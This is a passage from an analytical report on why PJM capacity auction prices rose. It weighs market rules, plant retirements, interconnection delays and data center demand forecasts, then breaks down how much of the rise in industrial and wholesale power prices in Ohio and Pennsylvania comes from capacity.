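Before publishing its data center studies, the monitor, Monitoring Analytics, examined how PJM's rules affected the 2025/26 auction. It tested each rule separately, again leaving everything else unchanged. Utility Dive reported those results in September 2024, and a month later the monitor tested three of the rules together.

| Feature of the 2025/26 auction | Estimated addition to the $14.7 billion total |
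|---|---|
| New method of accrediting plants | about $4.8 billion |
| Wind, solar, storage and other exempt capacity that owners did not offer | $4.1 billion |
| Two plants under special contracts, left out of supply | $4.3 billion |
| Gas plants credited only with their summer output | $2.7 billion to $8 billion |
| The last three together | $7.6 billion |

The accreditation figure comes from the monitor's finding that the new method raised the total by 49.1 percent. Utility Dive put the figure at about $4.4 billion. The new method gave less credit to gas plants, many of which had failed in the extreme cold of Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022. The method also lowered the requirement, as the capacity formula shows, but Joseph Bowring, the president of Monitoring Analytics, told a Pennsylvania House committee that it had reduced supply by much more (Bowring 2024, *Testimony of Joseph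 E. Bowring*).

PJM (2024) did not dispute the monitor's simulations but objected to its conclusions. It said the new rules had tightened the balance of supply and demand by nearly 2,700 megawatts, less than a fifth of the fall in surplus capacity since the previous auction. The monitor measured that fall differently, at 7,216 megawatts, which would make the rules' share more than a third. More importantly, both agree that a small loss of supply had a very large effect on the price.

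PJM also argued that the change in method was justified because plants had performed worse in emergencies than the old method assumed. It calculated that the auction would have cost $20.8 billion, considerably more than it did, if PJM had instead adopted changes the monitor recommended a year earlier.

The second row of the table covers owners of wind, solar and storage projects, whom PJM did not require to offer their capacity at the time. The monitor described their failure to offer it as withholding and said it had raised the price above the competitive level. PJM replied that the monitor had shown no evidence of motive. An owner whose only project sells no capacity gains nothing from a higher price, and some owners may have judged the penalties for failing to deliver too great a risk.

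The special contracts, known as reliability must-run agreements, are for plants that the grid still needs but whose owners want to close. Customers pay to keep such a plant open, usually until new transmission lines are ready. Two of Talen Energy's plants near Baltimore had these agreements. PJM counted on them when it calculated how much power the area needed to import, but left them out of the auction's supply, so customers were paying for the plants while the auction price rose as if they had closed.

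The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), the Sierra Club and three other groups challenged this in a September 2024 complaint, according to Energy Central's *Panels Debate PJM Capacity Market Design at OPSI Annual Meeting*. They argued that PJM should account for the output it expected from such plants. PJM replied that the plants' contracts did not necessarily carry the same obligations as a capacity commitment, and that adding the plants to the supply could lower the price just when the region needed new ones. PJM has since changed its approach. In the 2028/29 auction it offered certain plants under these contracts at $0, and it will credit the revenue to the customers who pay for them.

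The last item is summer ratings. Gas plants can produce more in cold air, but PJM limits their credit to what they can produce in summer, even though most of the risk in its model falls in winter. PJM agreed that it was not counting some winter capacity, but said the monitor had ignored limits on how much of it the grid could deliver.

These amounts overlap, so they cannot be added up. Together with the $9.3 billion for data centers, they come to at least $25 billion, while the whole auction was worth $14.7 billion. The monitor put the cost of the unoffered capacity at $4.1 billion and that of the two Talen plants at $4.3 billion, but correcting both would have saved only $5.1 billion. Restoring either one brings the price most of the way down the steep part of the demand curve, so restoring the other saves less. Removing data center demand would have the same effect, so any one of several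 changes could have prevented much of the first jump.

In 2025 PJM began requiring wind, solar and storage owners to offer their capacity. The capacity that owners kept out of the auction, with or without permission, fell from 9,819 megawatts at full output for 2025/26 to 1,984 for 2026/27, but the price still rose to the cap. Unoffered capacity can help explain the first jump in the price, but not the later rise.

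### Retirements and the slow arrival of new plants

By the next auction, owners had retired or signaled plans to retire about 6,600 megawatts of the generation that took part in the 2024/25 auction, according to PJM's *Tighter Supply/Demand Balance Drives Higher Pricing Across the Region*. Over the same period, forecast peak demand rose by 3,243 megawatts, from 150,640 to 153,883. The loss of old plants was about twice the growth in demand, although the two figures may not be measured the same way. A loss on that scale must have been one of the main causes of the first price jump.

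In the 2028/29 auction, PJM bought only 525 megawatts from new plants and upgrades to existing ones, against a shortfall of 6,831 megawatts. High prices are supposed to attract such replacements, and this was the fourth auction in a row with a price above $265.

Part of the delay came from the queue in which developers wait for permission to connect to the grid. PJM used to study projects one at a time, in the order developers applied, and a flood of applications, many of them speculative, overwhelmed the process. Gianna Murphy and Abraham Silverman found in a 2026 study, cited by Lahvis and colleagues, that new gas projects had taken an average of 7.4 years to get from application to agreement. PJM now studies projects in groups and requires larger deposits. Developers applied to connect about 220 gigawatts in the first full round under the new rules, though many such projects never get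 built.

A power plant project that secures a grid connection may still not get built. Developers cited local or state permits for 29 percent of the projects on which they asked PJM for more time between 2023 and 2025, and supply chains for 23 percent. Manufacturers of large gas turbines have long order backlogs, and developers of some new combined-cycle plants do not expect to open them until 2030 or later, while a data center can open within two or three years. Plants due for completion in 2026 and 2027 had reported costs of roughly $1,100 to $1,400 per kilowatt, but by early 2026 some estimates for new projects had reached $3,000. Data centers are also partly responsible for these delays and higher costs, because their growth around the world is one reason turbines are scarce.

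The compressed auction schedule made the problem worse, and PJM still held the 2028/29 auction only about 23 months before the delivery year. The effect is hard to estimate because nobody knows which plants developers would have built with more notice. Even three years would be too short for many gas projects now waiting for turbines. The auction also guarantees a price for only one year, and Lahvis and colleagues argue that this is not enough to persuade investors to build when demand forecasts and market rules may change.

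### Are data centers the primary reason?

The monitor has changed its emphasis. In the report that Bowring attached to his October 2024 testimony, the monitor said the extreme 2025/26 prices "were not primarily a result of the fundamentals" and blamed PJM's rules. By June 2025, according to the American Public Power Association, the monitor was saying that market conditions were "almost entirely the result of large load additions from data centers."

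The underlying estimates are compatible, since either better rules or fewer data centers would have lowered the 2025/26 price substantially. But the two descriptions give quite different impressions of the auction. E3 estimates that load growth caused about half of the first jump, which falls between them.

Data center advocates, including the industry's trade group, the Data Center Coalition, point to plant retirements and transmission bottlenecks to explain the price rise. Retirements are a strong explanation for 2025/26, but bottlenecks are a less convincing one for the capacity price because every zone has cleared at the same price in the last three auctions. Transmission can still limit supply, since some new plants have to wait for grid upgrades before they can connect.

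The monitor responds to such arguments that data center growth is the primary reason for the tight market, and that it is misleading to call the high prices a simple matter of supply and demand. It distinguishes ordinary growth, which plant owners could have kept up with, from a sudden and very uncertain increase from one industry. Lahvis and colleagues also call data centers the primary driver, but they rely largely on figures from the monitor and PJM, so their finding is not independent. PJM has blamed the 2027/28 shortfall on the surge in data center demand and global supply chain problems.

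The later auctions support the monitor's account more clearly than the first one does. Total supply in PJM's region, at full output, fell from 202,377 megawatts for 2024/25 to 195,853 the following year, which fits the retirement explanation. By 2028/29 it had recovered to 202,288. That total included more solar and battery projects, so not all of the megawatts were equally useful, and PJM's target reserve margin had risen by about two percentage points since 2025/26. But the region was no longer short of plants compared with 2024/25, when capacity cost $28.92.

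Demand, however, had grown. PJM's reliability requirement for 2028/29 implies a forecast peak of about 165,950 megawatts, roughly 12,070 more than for 2025/26. Forecast data center demand rose by 13,543 megawatts over the same period, so without data centers PJM would have been planning for a slightly lower peak in 2028/29 than in 2025/26. Whether the forecasts are too high is disputed.

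## Is the shortage real, or a product of forecasts and market rules?

PJM's shortfall of 6,831 megawatts is the gap between the capacity it has secured for 2028/29 and the capacity it expects to need. PJM's higher reserve target and its demand forecast could each explain the gap, but the derating of plants does not. The gap would close if about 44 percent of the new data center demand in the forecast failed to appear, a large but not implausible error.

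The Ohio Manufacturers' Association has made the fullest case that the shortage is artificial, and it blames PJM and the utilities more than the data centers themselves. In *PJM Auction Manufactures Scarcity on Paper and Sends Customers the Bill* (2026), the association's response to the July auction, president Ryan Augsburger argued that PJM counts uncertain demand as guaranteed, raises the amount of capacity it says it needs and limits the supply that can compete.

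RunnerStone, the association's energy consultant, had made similar points in a January 2026 memo on the previous auction. According to the association's summary, *New OMA Analysis Spotlights PJM Price Drivers, Reinforces Call for Reform* (2026), RunnerStone blamed compressed auction schedules, a multiyear pause on new applications to connect power plants, higher reserve targets and further derating of existing plants.

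### Where the other 64,000 megawatts went

The association points out that PJM bought only 138,318 megawatts in the auction although it lists 202,288 megawatts of installed capacity. The first figure is accredited capacity, while the second is the full output of everything eligible, including capacity that already serves customers outside the auction. PJM's auction report contains the figures needed to reconcile the two.

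| | Megawatts |
|---|---|
| All eligible capacity, at full output | 202,288 |
| Committed by utilities that supply their own customers outside the auction | −13,766 |
| Exported or removed from PJM's market | −2,334 |
| Excused from the auction or not offered | −6,203 |
| Offered in the auction, at full output | 179,986 |
| The same offers as accredited capacity | 139,595 |
| Bought in the auction | 138,318 |

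PJM bought nearly all the capacity offered. Most of what it turned down was about 870 megawatts of winter-only wind capacity, which it can buy only if it can pair it with summer-only capacity. Owners were required to offer only 279 megawatts of the capacity they did not offer.

Derating accounts for about 40,400 megawatts of the difference, but it does not create the shortfall, because PJM derates its requirement in the same way. With capacity counted at full output, the region is 8,716 megawatts short of its target, compared with 6,831 megawatts in accredited terms.

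PJM also derated plants less in the July 2026 auction than in the previous one. Mainly for that reason, owners' accredited offers rose by 3,447 megawatts, although they offered only 528 megawatts more capacity before derating. The same change raised PJM's capacity requirement by about 2,300 megawatts, and growth in forecast demand raised it by about another 1,300.

The ratings are still open to dispute. In a survey PJM (2025) conducted after the December 2025 auction, some participants asked it to reconsider its accreditation method and to rate plants individually. The July 2026 heat wave is not enough to show that the ratings are too low, because it covered only one summer week and PJM's model puts most of the risk in winter. Outages that week reached 10.6 percent of generation, well below the average derating of about 22 percent, but that average includes wind and solar.

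### The reserve target and the missing plants

The association's argument about the reserve target is stronger. PJM's target was 14.7 percent for 2021/22, 17.8 percent for 2025/26 and 20 percent in the last two auctions. Its capacity for 2028/29 gives a reserve margin of 14.7 percent, which would have met the 2021/22 target. It would still have fallen short of the 2025/26 target, but by about three percentage points instead of five.

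The once-in-ten-years standard behind the target has not changed, but PJM now estimates that meeting it takes more generating capacity, partly because the estimate allows for many plants failing at once. Anyone who wants a lower target has to show that this estimate is wrong or accept more risk. Demand matters just as much, because the same plants would have met even the 20 percent target if forecast demand had stayed at its 2024/25 level.

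PJM says that missing the target means thinner reserves and more risk, but that the system may still serve everyone reliably.

PJM bought 525 megawatts of new supply, 317 from new plants and 208 from upgrades. The association does not dispute this total, which it calls the lowest in ten years, but it also says that more than 6,000 megawatts of new gas, solar and battery resources cleared, and that coal plant closures and a fall in demand response largely offset them. Capacity from gas, solar and batteries did rise by about 6,600 megawatts. Most of the increase was gas, and PJM attributes the gas increase largely to higher accreditation, plants that switched fuel, and existing plants that had been excused from an earlier auction. The 525 megawatts is the amount of new supply before subtracting closures.

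PJM concedes in its *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Reserve Target Shortfall Report* (2026) that its old connection process was a primary source of delay. Plants due to open by June 2027 had probably applied to connect between 2015 and 2021.

PJM says the main obstacles are now permits and equipment. Projects totaling about 57 gigawatts have finished its studies and have signed or been offered connection agreements, but many remain unbuilt. Since 2020, developers have given up agreements for about 24 gigawatts, including 13.5 gigawatts of gas. But PJM is assessing its own process, and some of those developers may have given up because they lost their financing or sites during years in the queue.

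### The heat wave of July 2026

On 8 July 2026, six days before the auction results, the association argued that a record heat wave had shown there was power to spare. In *The Grid Performed, PJM's Crisis Narrative Did Not* (2026), it calculated that during the hottest hours of 2 July PJM averaged about 9,700 megawatts of reserves that could respond within 30 minutes, compared with an average requirement of about 3,200. Even in the tightest hour, reserves were 55 percent above the requirement.

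By then PJM had taken a series of emergency steps. Its log of July operations lists them (PJM, 2026), and *Hot Weather Operations and Load Management Events, July 2-3* describes them in more detail (Baker, 2026).

| Time on 2 July | What happened |
|---|---|
| 13:30 | The first demand response customers had to begin cutting their use, after notice that morning |
| 17:00 | PJM called on customers with generators that may run only in a grid emergency |
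| 17:18 | PJM declared a maximum generation emergency in the Mid-Atlantic and Dominion areas |
| 17:32 | PJM warned that large loads there might have to switch to backup generators |
| 17:36 | PJM ordered every available plant in the Baltimore, Washington and Dominion zones to full output |
| 17:55 | Demand on the grid peaked at 162,713 megawatts |

PJM called for about 6,113 megawatts of demand response that day and 5,037 the next. These figures are the reductions expected by the companies managing demand response, not measured results. Dajewski (2026) reports in *June Hot Weather Operations* that 94 generating units with about 3,250 megawatts of capacity also ran beyond their permit limits during the week, under a federal emergency order. Outages were 18,363 megawatts at the 2 July peak, compared with a seasonal norm of about 12,800.

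If the reserve requirement in the tightest hour was close to the average, reserves 55 percent above it left PJM about 1,800 megawatts to spare. That is less than a third of the demand response PJM had called on. Without those cuts in demand, PJM would probably have fallen below its required reserves.

The association can fairly reply that customers had already paid for demand response as capacity, and that a heat wave is when PJM should use it. No customers lost power because of a shortage. But PJM kept the power on by using much of what it had bought, so the episode is poor evidence of a large surplus.

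The region can also have enough reserves overall and still struggle to supply some areas. A spare plant in Ohio is little help to Virginia when the lines between them are full. Transmission limits and plant outages made the Baltimore, Washington and Dominion zones the hardest to supply that evening, according to an account from ReliabilityFirst, which oversees grid reliability in much of the region (Hanson, 2026, *July 2026 heat dome events highlight environmental, situational awareness risk factors*). Even so, PJM never had to order data centers to switch to their backup generators.

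Whether demand set a record depends on how it is measured. The association wrote that demand had approached levels seen before, and the metered peak was below the 165,563 megawatts of August 2006. PJM's record of 168,158 megawatts is an estimate of what demand would have been without demand response. A PJM spokesperson told S&P Global on 10 July that confirming it would take about 60 days.

The heat wave is weaker evidence about 2028. PJM bought a reserve margin of 18.9 percent for 2026/27 and 14.7 percent for 2028/29, and the later figure assumes that thousands of megawatts of data centers will open in between.

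### How a planned data center enters the forecast

PJM models ordinary demand itself but relies on utilities to report large additions. Each year utilities and other suppliers submit "large load adjustment" requests, listing the extra demand they expect each future year from data centers and other big projects. PJM reviews the requests, decides how much to include, and publishes its forecast in January. At the latest forecast pool requirement, 1,000 megawatts of expected data center demand adds about 940 megawatts to the capacity PJM must buy.

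Utilities have some reason to forecast high demand, because they earn a regulated return on transmission lines and higher forecasts justify building more of them. If the data centers never open, other customers can end up paying for the lines as well as the capacity.

The Maryland Office of People's Counsel, which represents the state's residential utility customers, found in *Large Load Adjustments for the 2026 Load Forecast* (2025) that utilities had asked PJM to add about 32 gigawatts to its demand forecast for 2028 and 60 gigawatts for 2030. The previous year's forecast had added 19 and 33 gigawatts for those years.

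Those numbers looked improbable next to national forecasts. The US Department of Energy expected data center demand to grow by 50 gigawatts nationwide by 2030, with about 15 in the PJM region. Goldman Sachs expected 47 gigawatts nationally, and PJM's share would be about 7.5. The People's Counsel also estimated that 32 gigawatts of data centers would cost around $1 trillion to build, at $30 billion per gigawatt. It compared this with reports that the largest AI companies would spend $325 billion on data centers nationwide in 2025.

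The cost comparison is weaker than it looks because it compares several years of construction with one year of spending. PJM also has the world's largest concentration of data centers, so its share of national data center investment should be well above its share of the population, which is one fifth. Even so, the requests would have required most of the country's data center investment to go to PJM.

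PJM did not accept all of the utilities' requests. According to the market monitor, PJM's forecast for 2028/29 includes 16.4 gigawatts from new data centers and growth at existing ones. That is about half of what utilities had requested for 2028, though the two measures may not match exactly. It is still higher than the Energy Department's estimate for the PJM region, which is for a date two years later.

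### The Ohio forecasts

In Ohio the argument centers on AEP Ohio, which expects demand in its territory to nearly triple over the next decade. Its large load forecast fell from 30 gigawatts to 13 after it introduced a special tariff for data centers, according to Energy Central's *Manufacturers say AEP Ohio still inflating data center demand after halving forecast*. The tariff makes a data center pay for at least 85 percent of the power it reserves, even if it uses less. More than half of the forecast disappeared once developers had to commit money, which suggests that much of it was speculative and that the rest is more solid.

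The Ohio Manufacturers' Association says the remaining forecast is still at least 3.3 gigawatts too high. It argues that the tariff inflates expected demand by more than 40 percent per data center (Ohio Manufacturers' Association, 2026). That would follow if AEP Ohio forecast that data centers would draw 85 percent of their reserved power when they actually draw about 60 percent. A minimum payment shows that a customer is serious, but not how much power it will use at the peak.

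Canary Media reported in September 2026 that AEP Ohio had signed contracts for 17.8 gigawatts of data center demand, due to arrive in stages through 2035. It also reported that staff at Ohio's utility commission had found some double counting in the utility's expected data center growth.

Jonathan Koomey, a researcher on computing and energy use, gave Canary Media reasons to distrust forecasts that extend recent trends. Computing tends to become more efficient, and demand for AI services may not support every planned project. Developers also propose the same project in several places while they look for the best deal, so more than one utility may count it. Koomey argues that the outcome is deeply uncertain, not that demand will not grow.

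In a July 2025 letter to PJM's board, the Ohio Manufacturers' Association (2025) acknowledged that AI data centers were creating new electricity needs but claimed that PJM had enough generation "now and in the near term." That claim is harder to defend after two capacity auctions fell short. Asim Haque, a PJM executive vice president, went beyond the association's own words when he told Canary Media that it was effectively saying load growth was not real, a view he called "both naive and irresponsible."

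PJM tightened its screening in January 2026 with guidance that changed the forecasting process and gave states more opportunity to review large load adjustments. Critics told Canary Media this was not enough. That month PJM also raised its long-range forecast of average summer growth from 2 percent a year to 2.4 percent, although it slightly lowered its forecast for the next few years.

### How wrong would the forecast have to be?

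The near-term revisions may matter more to factories. PJM ran the 2026/27 auction with a forecast peak of 159,329 megawatts, according to its *2027/2028 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2025). By August 2026, Lahvis and colleagues cited a PJM forecast of 156 gigawatts for the same summer. The later figure is about 2 percent lower, though the two may not be defined identically. The auction's reserve margin came out very close to the target, so a forecast 2 percent lower would probably have brought the price below the cap. PJM also lowered its 2027/28 forecast after the December 2025 auction had set the price, as Charles River Associates' *Grid Under Pressure* notes.

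Correcting an error of that size would not have removed the 6,831-megawatt shortfall in July 2026. PJM would have had to lower its peak demand forecast by about 7,300 megawatts, which equals 44 percent of the new data center demand in the forecast.

Even if supply had exactly met the requirement, the price would still have been at the cap. PJM estimates that without the cap the auction would have cleared at $554.72 in most of the region, so the demand curve would still have given a price of around $440 with no shortfall. The forecast would have had to be roughly 8,800 megawatts lower, more than half of the new data center demand, to bring the price below $325. Small exaggerations by one utility therefore could not explain the latest price. Removing the 3.3 gigawatts that the association disputes in AEP Ohio's forecast would close less than half of the shortfall, even if all of it were due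 by 2028.

### Senate Bill 457

The association's main remedy is Ohio Senate Bill 457, the *Electricity Forecast Integrity Act*. Mark Romanchuk, a Republican, and Paula Hicks-Hudson, a Democrat, introduced it on 8 June 2026.

Under the bill, each electric utility would have to file its forecast with the state utility commission every year and report whether each customer seeking 50 megawatts or more had signed a contract, withdrawn or started taking power. An independent reviewer would investigate the forecast and produce its own within 90 days. After a public hearing, the commission would choose the more accurate of the two, and the utility could then submit it to PJM. If neither was good enough, the utility would have to file again, and it could face penalties after two bad forecasts in a row.

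The commission would also have to consider whether data center developers were looking at other sites. This requirement addresses Koomey's concern about duplicate projects, but a reviewer in Ohio may have trouble finding out what a developer has told a utility in Virginia. The bill covers only Ohio's utilities, and PJM would still decide what goes into its regional forecast.

The bill's supporters include the Buckeye Institute, a free-market think tank, and Maureen Willis, the state's consumer advocate, according to the Ohio Senate's *Senators Romanchuk and Hicks-Hudson Hosted News Conference on Electricity Forecast Integrity Act* (2026). People can support the bill without believing that the shortage is invented. Willis told Gongwer that customers should not have to pay record prices and still face growing reliability concerns (*Lawmakers say state positioned to weather expected PJM shortage*,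 2026).

The bill went to the Senate Public Utilities Committee on 10 June. The legislature's status page listed no further action as of August (Ohio House of Representatives, *Senate Bill 457*, 2026). The bill will lapse unless lawmakers pass it before their two-year session ends at the end of 2026.

### What would settle it

The best test of whether the shortage is real will be how much data center demand appears by the summers of 2027 and 2028. PJM's auctions assumed about 17,100 megawatts in 2027 and 21,500 in 2028, including data centers already running. PJM forecast a total peak of about 165,950 megawatts for 2028. If the actual peak, adjusted to normal weather, is below about 158,700 megawatts, PJM will have had enough capacity to meet its 20 percent reserve target. If the peak is near the forecast, the shortage will have been real by PJM's standard, even if there are no blackouts.

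A low peak would not fully prove the critics right, because some data centers may open late due to a lack of transformers or grid connections rather than weak demand. PJM could reduce the uncertainty sooner by publishing how many of the data centers in each forecast have opened and how much power they draw at the peak.

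## How much have industrial power prices risen, and how much of that is capacity?

Average industrial power prices rose by about a fifth in both Ohio and Pennsylvania from 2024 to 2025, and the rise was steeper by the end of 2025. Capacity accounts for about a third of the increase in PJM's wholesale costs between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. That share would be much higher without January and February 2026, when energy was very expensive. From March to June 2026, capacity made up nearly four-fifths of the increase.

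### Prices for industry and for households

Reuters calculated from Energy Department data that the average industrial power price in December 2025 was 31 percent higher than a year earlier in Pennsylvania and 26 percent higher in Ohio, compared with 7 percent nationwide. Household prices rose 14 percent in Pennsylvania and 9 percent in Ohio, according to the full article in Inside Retail.

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the department's statistical agency, also publishes annual averages, which rose less. The table gives them in cents per kilowatt-hour.

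| | 2024 | 2025 | Rise in cents | Rise in percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania, industrial | 7.87 | 9.36 | 1.49 | 19% |
| Pennsylvania, households | 17.77 | 19.30 | 1.53 | 9% |
| Ohio, industrial | 7.10 | 8.52 | 1.42 | 20% |
| Ohio, households | 15.99 | 16.96 | 0.97 | 6% |

The 2024 prices for Pennsylvania are from EIA's *2024 Total Electric Industry*, and those for Ohio are from ratewatt's *Ohio Electricity*, an unofficial copy of EIA data. The 2025 prices are also EIA data, taken from the US Chamber of Commerce's *2025 Electricity Price Map* (Knakmuhs 2026).

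In Pennsylvania, industrial and household prices rose by almost the same number of cents. The percentage increase was twice as large for industry because its starting price was less than half that of households. In Ohio, the lower starting price explains only part of the difference in percentages. If Ohio's industrial price had risen by only 0.97 cents, as its household price did, the increase would have been 14 percent instead of 20.

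The December figures follow the same pattern. In November 2025 the industrial price was 10.40 cents in Pennsylvania and 9.33 in Ohio, according to utilitychk's *Ohio vs Pennsylvania*, another unofficial copy. If December's prices were similar, the increases Reuters reported would be about 2.5 cents for both industry and households in Pennsylvania, and about 1.9 cents for industry and 1.5 for households in Ohio. The national industrial price rose only 0.57 cents, from 7.96 to 8.53, according to YCharts' *US Average Retail Price of Electricity in the Industrial Sector*.

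An increase of 1.42 cents per kilowatt-hour adds about $1.2 million a year to the power bill of a plant that draws a steady 10 megawatts. That matters a great deal to a manufacturer that uses a lot of power and competes with firms in other states, though a household may find its own increase harder to bear.

### Prices in 2026

Ohio's industrial price averaged 10.53 cents per kilowatt-hour in the first three months of 2026, compared with 8.94 nationally, according to hiinformation's *Ohio Electricity Rates*. Pennsylvania's was 10.33 cents in March, according to electricityrateperkwh. Both sites republish EIA data. Both states' 2024 averages were below the national price for December 2024, but by early 2026 their industrial customers were paying well over the national average.

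Power prices across all customer types rose 21.9 percent in Ohio and 19.5 percent in Pennsylvania between February 2025 and February 2026, according to EIA data reported by Utility Dive (2026). The national increase was 9 percent.

The increases had slowed by August. EIA's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026) lists the three largest increases that month, the smallest of which was 14 percent, in the District of Columbia. Ohio and Pennsylvania are not on the list, so average prices in both states rose by at most 14 percent. Slower growth was to be expected because the larger of the two capacity price increases had taken effect more than a year earlier, though customers were still paying for it.

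Nationally, the industrial price rose 7.3 percent in the year to August 2026, to 9.64 cents, and the household price rose 3.4 percent, to 18.16 cents. The increases were about 0.66 and 0.60 cents, so the lower starting price for industry again accounts for most of the difference between the percentages.

### What the averages leave out

EIA calculates the average price for a group of customers by dividing suppliers' revenue from that group by the kilowatt-hours sold to it. It does not collect the rates customers pay, so the average can rise even if nobody's rates do. Suppose a factory pays $50,000 a month in fixed charges plus $50 for each megawatt-hour. If it uses 2,000 megawatt-hours, it pays an average of $75 per megawatt-hour. If orders fall and it uses only 1,600, the average rises to $81.25, an increase of 8 percent. A capacity charge works like a fixed charge because the factory's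 peak load contribution stays the same all year.

The average increase also depends on the mix of customers, and few factories will have had exactly that increase. EIA's industrial group includes mines and farms as well as factories, and a state's average price can rise because a large plant with cheap power has closed. The average also combines factories that paid the new capacity price from June 2025 with others whose fixed-price contracts had not yet run out.

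Reuters' percentages compare December 2024 with December 2025. They are a reasonable measure of how far prices had risen by the end of the year, but they overstate the increase in what industry paid over 2025 as a whole. Customers paid the old capacity price for the first five months of 2025, so the annual average includes only seven months of the increase, while the December comparison captures all of it. A single month can still be misleading because weather and fuel prices vary, and EIA estimates its monthly figures from a sample and may revise them.

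### How much of the retail increase could be capacity?

The hypothetical 10-megawatt factory gives a rough estimate of capacity's share of the price increase. In most of Ohio, its capacity charge rose from about $117,000 in 2024/25 to about $925,000 in 2025/26. If the factory ran at 10 megawatts around the clock, the increase would be about 0.9 cents per kilowatt-hour, about half of the estimated 1.9-cent rise in Ohio's industrial price. In PPL's territory in Pennsylvania, where capacity already cost more, the increase would be about 0.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a third of the rise in that state's industrial price.

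Capacity would account for more of the increase at a factory that runs less steadily, and perhaps none of it at a factory that signed a fixed-price contract before the auction.

Energy probably accounted for much of the rest. PJM's average energy cost rose from $31.98 per megawatt-hour in 2024 to $48.32 in 2025, according to David Gardiner and Associates' *PJM Wholesale Cost Updates* (2026), which compiles the market monitor's data for state consumer advocates. Utility Dive reported that the national benchmark price of natural gas was 88.5 percent higher in November 2025 than a year earlier.

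The combined wholesale cost of energy and capacity rose by about 2.6 cents per kilowatt-hour from 2024 to 2025, well above the increase in either state's average industrial price. Fixed-price contracts are one likely reason for the gap. If so, some of the wholesale increase had not yet reached factories by the end of 2025, and they would pay it as they renewed their contracts.

### The wholesale increase, component by component

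Monitoring Analytics, PJM's market monitor, breaks down the wholesale cost of power for the first six months of each year. Its figures are averages for all customers in the region, in dollars per megawatt-hour. Ten dollars per megawatt-hour is one cent per kilowatt-hour.

| | January–June 2025 | January–June 2026 | Increase | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | $49.21 | $72.68 | $23.47 | 61% |
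| Capacity | $6.39 | $19.61 | $13.22 | 34% |
| Transmission | $18.82 | $19.88 | $1.06 | 3% |
| Other grid services and administration | $1.73 | $2.32 | $0.59 | 2% |
| Total | $76.16 | $114.50 | $38.34 | 100% |

Capacity costs tripled, by far the largest percentage increase among the main components, but energy added nearly twice as much to the total because it started out so much larger. The split was similar for 2025 as a whole, when the wholesale bill rose 54 percent to $67 billion and capacity accounted for about a third of the increase, based on the shares Utility Dive (2026) reported.

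These averages overstate how much capacity adds to the power costs of a factory that runs around the clock, because most customers use power less steadily. Such a factory's capacity charge for 2025/26 works out to about $10.60 per megawatt-hour, compared with a regional average of nearly $20 in the first half of 2026.

### Two expensive months

Nearly all of the increase in energy costs came in January and February, when severe cold pushed up demand and fuel prices. Energy averaged $122.11 per megawatt-hour over those two months, twice the $61.08 of a year earlier, according to Monitoring Analytics (2026). January was higher, at $155.39, which included $10.81 for uplift, up from $0.68 in December. PJM pays uplift to plants it has ordered to run if market prices don't cover their costs.

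January and February account for more than 90 percent of the half-year increase in energy costs, assuming they made up the same share of demand in both years. From March to June, energy cost about $44 per megawatt-hour, only about $2 more than in the same months of 2025. Capacity costs rose by about $13, out of a total increase of about $17.

Capacity accounted for about a third of the increase over the half-year, but nearly four-fifths after the winter. The spring comparison is also biased, because energy had already become more expensive by the spring of 2025. Compared with the 2024 average, energy from March to June 2026 cost about $12 more and capacity about $18 more. Capacity was therefore the larger cause over that longer period, although comparing four months with a full year is rough.

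Cold weather, too, explains only part of the winter prices. Monitoring Analytics (2026) attributes 45.3 percent of the half-year increase in energy prices to transmission constraint penalty factors and 34.9 percent to fuel. A penalty factor is a price for overloading a power line. When PJM cannot find a cheaper way to keep the flow within the line's limit, that price feeds into the price of energy in the affected areas. The cold put more strain on the lines, but PJM's market rules set the size of the penalty.

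The winter price spike hit some factories much harder than others. Those that bought energy at hourly prices, including large customers on default service in Pennsylvania, paid January's prices directly. Working at night would not have helped, because in both January and February average prices were about $25 per megawatt-hour higher off-peak (nights and weekends) than during working hours. A factory with a fixed energy price would have avoided the spike until its contract came up for renewal.

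Households also paid more for energy. The Pennsylvania Independent Fiscal Office's *Pennsylvania Electricity Update* (2026) found that the average default supply price for households was 15 percent higher in 2026, through November, than in 2025. It attributes recent increases largely to wholesale energy costs and partly to spending on local distribution.

High energy prices can fall within weeks. By August 2026, PJM's wholesale energy prices and natural gas prices in most of the country were near their lowest in a year. But PJM has already set capacity prices through May 2029, at $325 per megawatt-day or more, so a mild winter would lower a factory's energy costs but not its capacity charge.

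Capacity cost $14.02 per megawatt-hour in 2018, slightly more than in 2025, and then fell to $3.65 by 2024, according to David Gardiner and Associates' figures. Much of the 2025 increase therefore returned capacity to its earlier cost, before adjusting for inflation. The $19.61 of early 2026 is higher than the average for any year from 2001 to 2025. Customers also paid high energy prices in early 2026. Energy was about as expensive in 2022, at $73.09, but capacity cost only $9.00 that year.

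### The $11.11 estimate

Wholesale power cost $114.50 per megawatt-hour in the first half of 2026. Monitoring Analytics estimates that it would have cost $103.40 if data centers had not raised the cost of capacity. The difference, $11.11 before rounding, comes from the auction reruns for 2025/26 and 2026/27, so it has the same limitations as those reruns.

The monitor describes the $11.11 as a 9.7 percent increase, but that figure is its share of the total with data centers included. Measured against the total without them, the increase is 10.7 percent. The $11.11 is also more than half of what capacity cost in those six months, which is a more useful comparison for factories.

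By this estimate, data centers caused at most $11.11 of the past year's $38.34 increase through capacity, or 29 percent. That limit assumes they added nothing in the first half of 2025. The true share is a little lower, because they had already raised the capacity price that customers began paying in June 2025.

With July included, the estimate falls to $10.48, or 9 percent of an average total of $116.53, Utility Dive (2026) reported. July was the second month at the 2026/27 capacity price, and the monitor attributes a smaller part of that price to data centers.

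The $11.11 excludes any effect on energy and transmission costs, which the monitor also expects data centers to raise. Data centers add to demand in nearly every hour, so PJM has to run more expensive plants to meet it. They can also contribute to the line overloads that trigger penalty factors.

The full effect of data centers on wholesale costs is probably larger than $11.11 per megawatt-hour once energy costs are included, but the available figures don't show by how much. Electricity use in the region grew by 2.5 percent between the two half-years. From January to early July, average demand grew by 3.4 percent off-peak and 2.3 percent on-peak. Data centers could explain the faster off-peak growth, but so could a run of cold nights. Data centers would have added another $2.35 per megawatt-hour if they caused a tenth of the increase in energy costs, or nearly $6 if they caused a quarter.

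### Can load growth lower prices?

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, a consulting firm, found that growth in electricity demand lowered average retail prices in some states in the years before 2025. This can happen because much of what customers pay covers the fixed cost of power lines and other equipment. Where the grid has room to spare, a new customer adds little to those costs and helps pay for them, so everyone else's share goes down.

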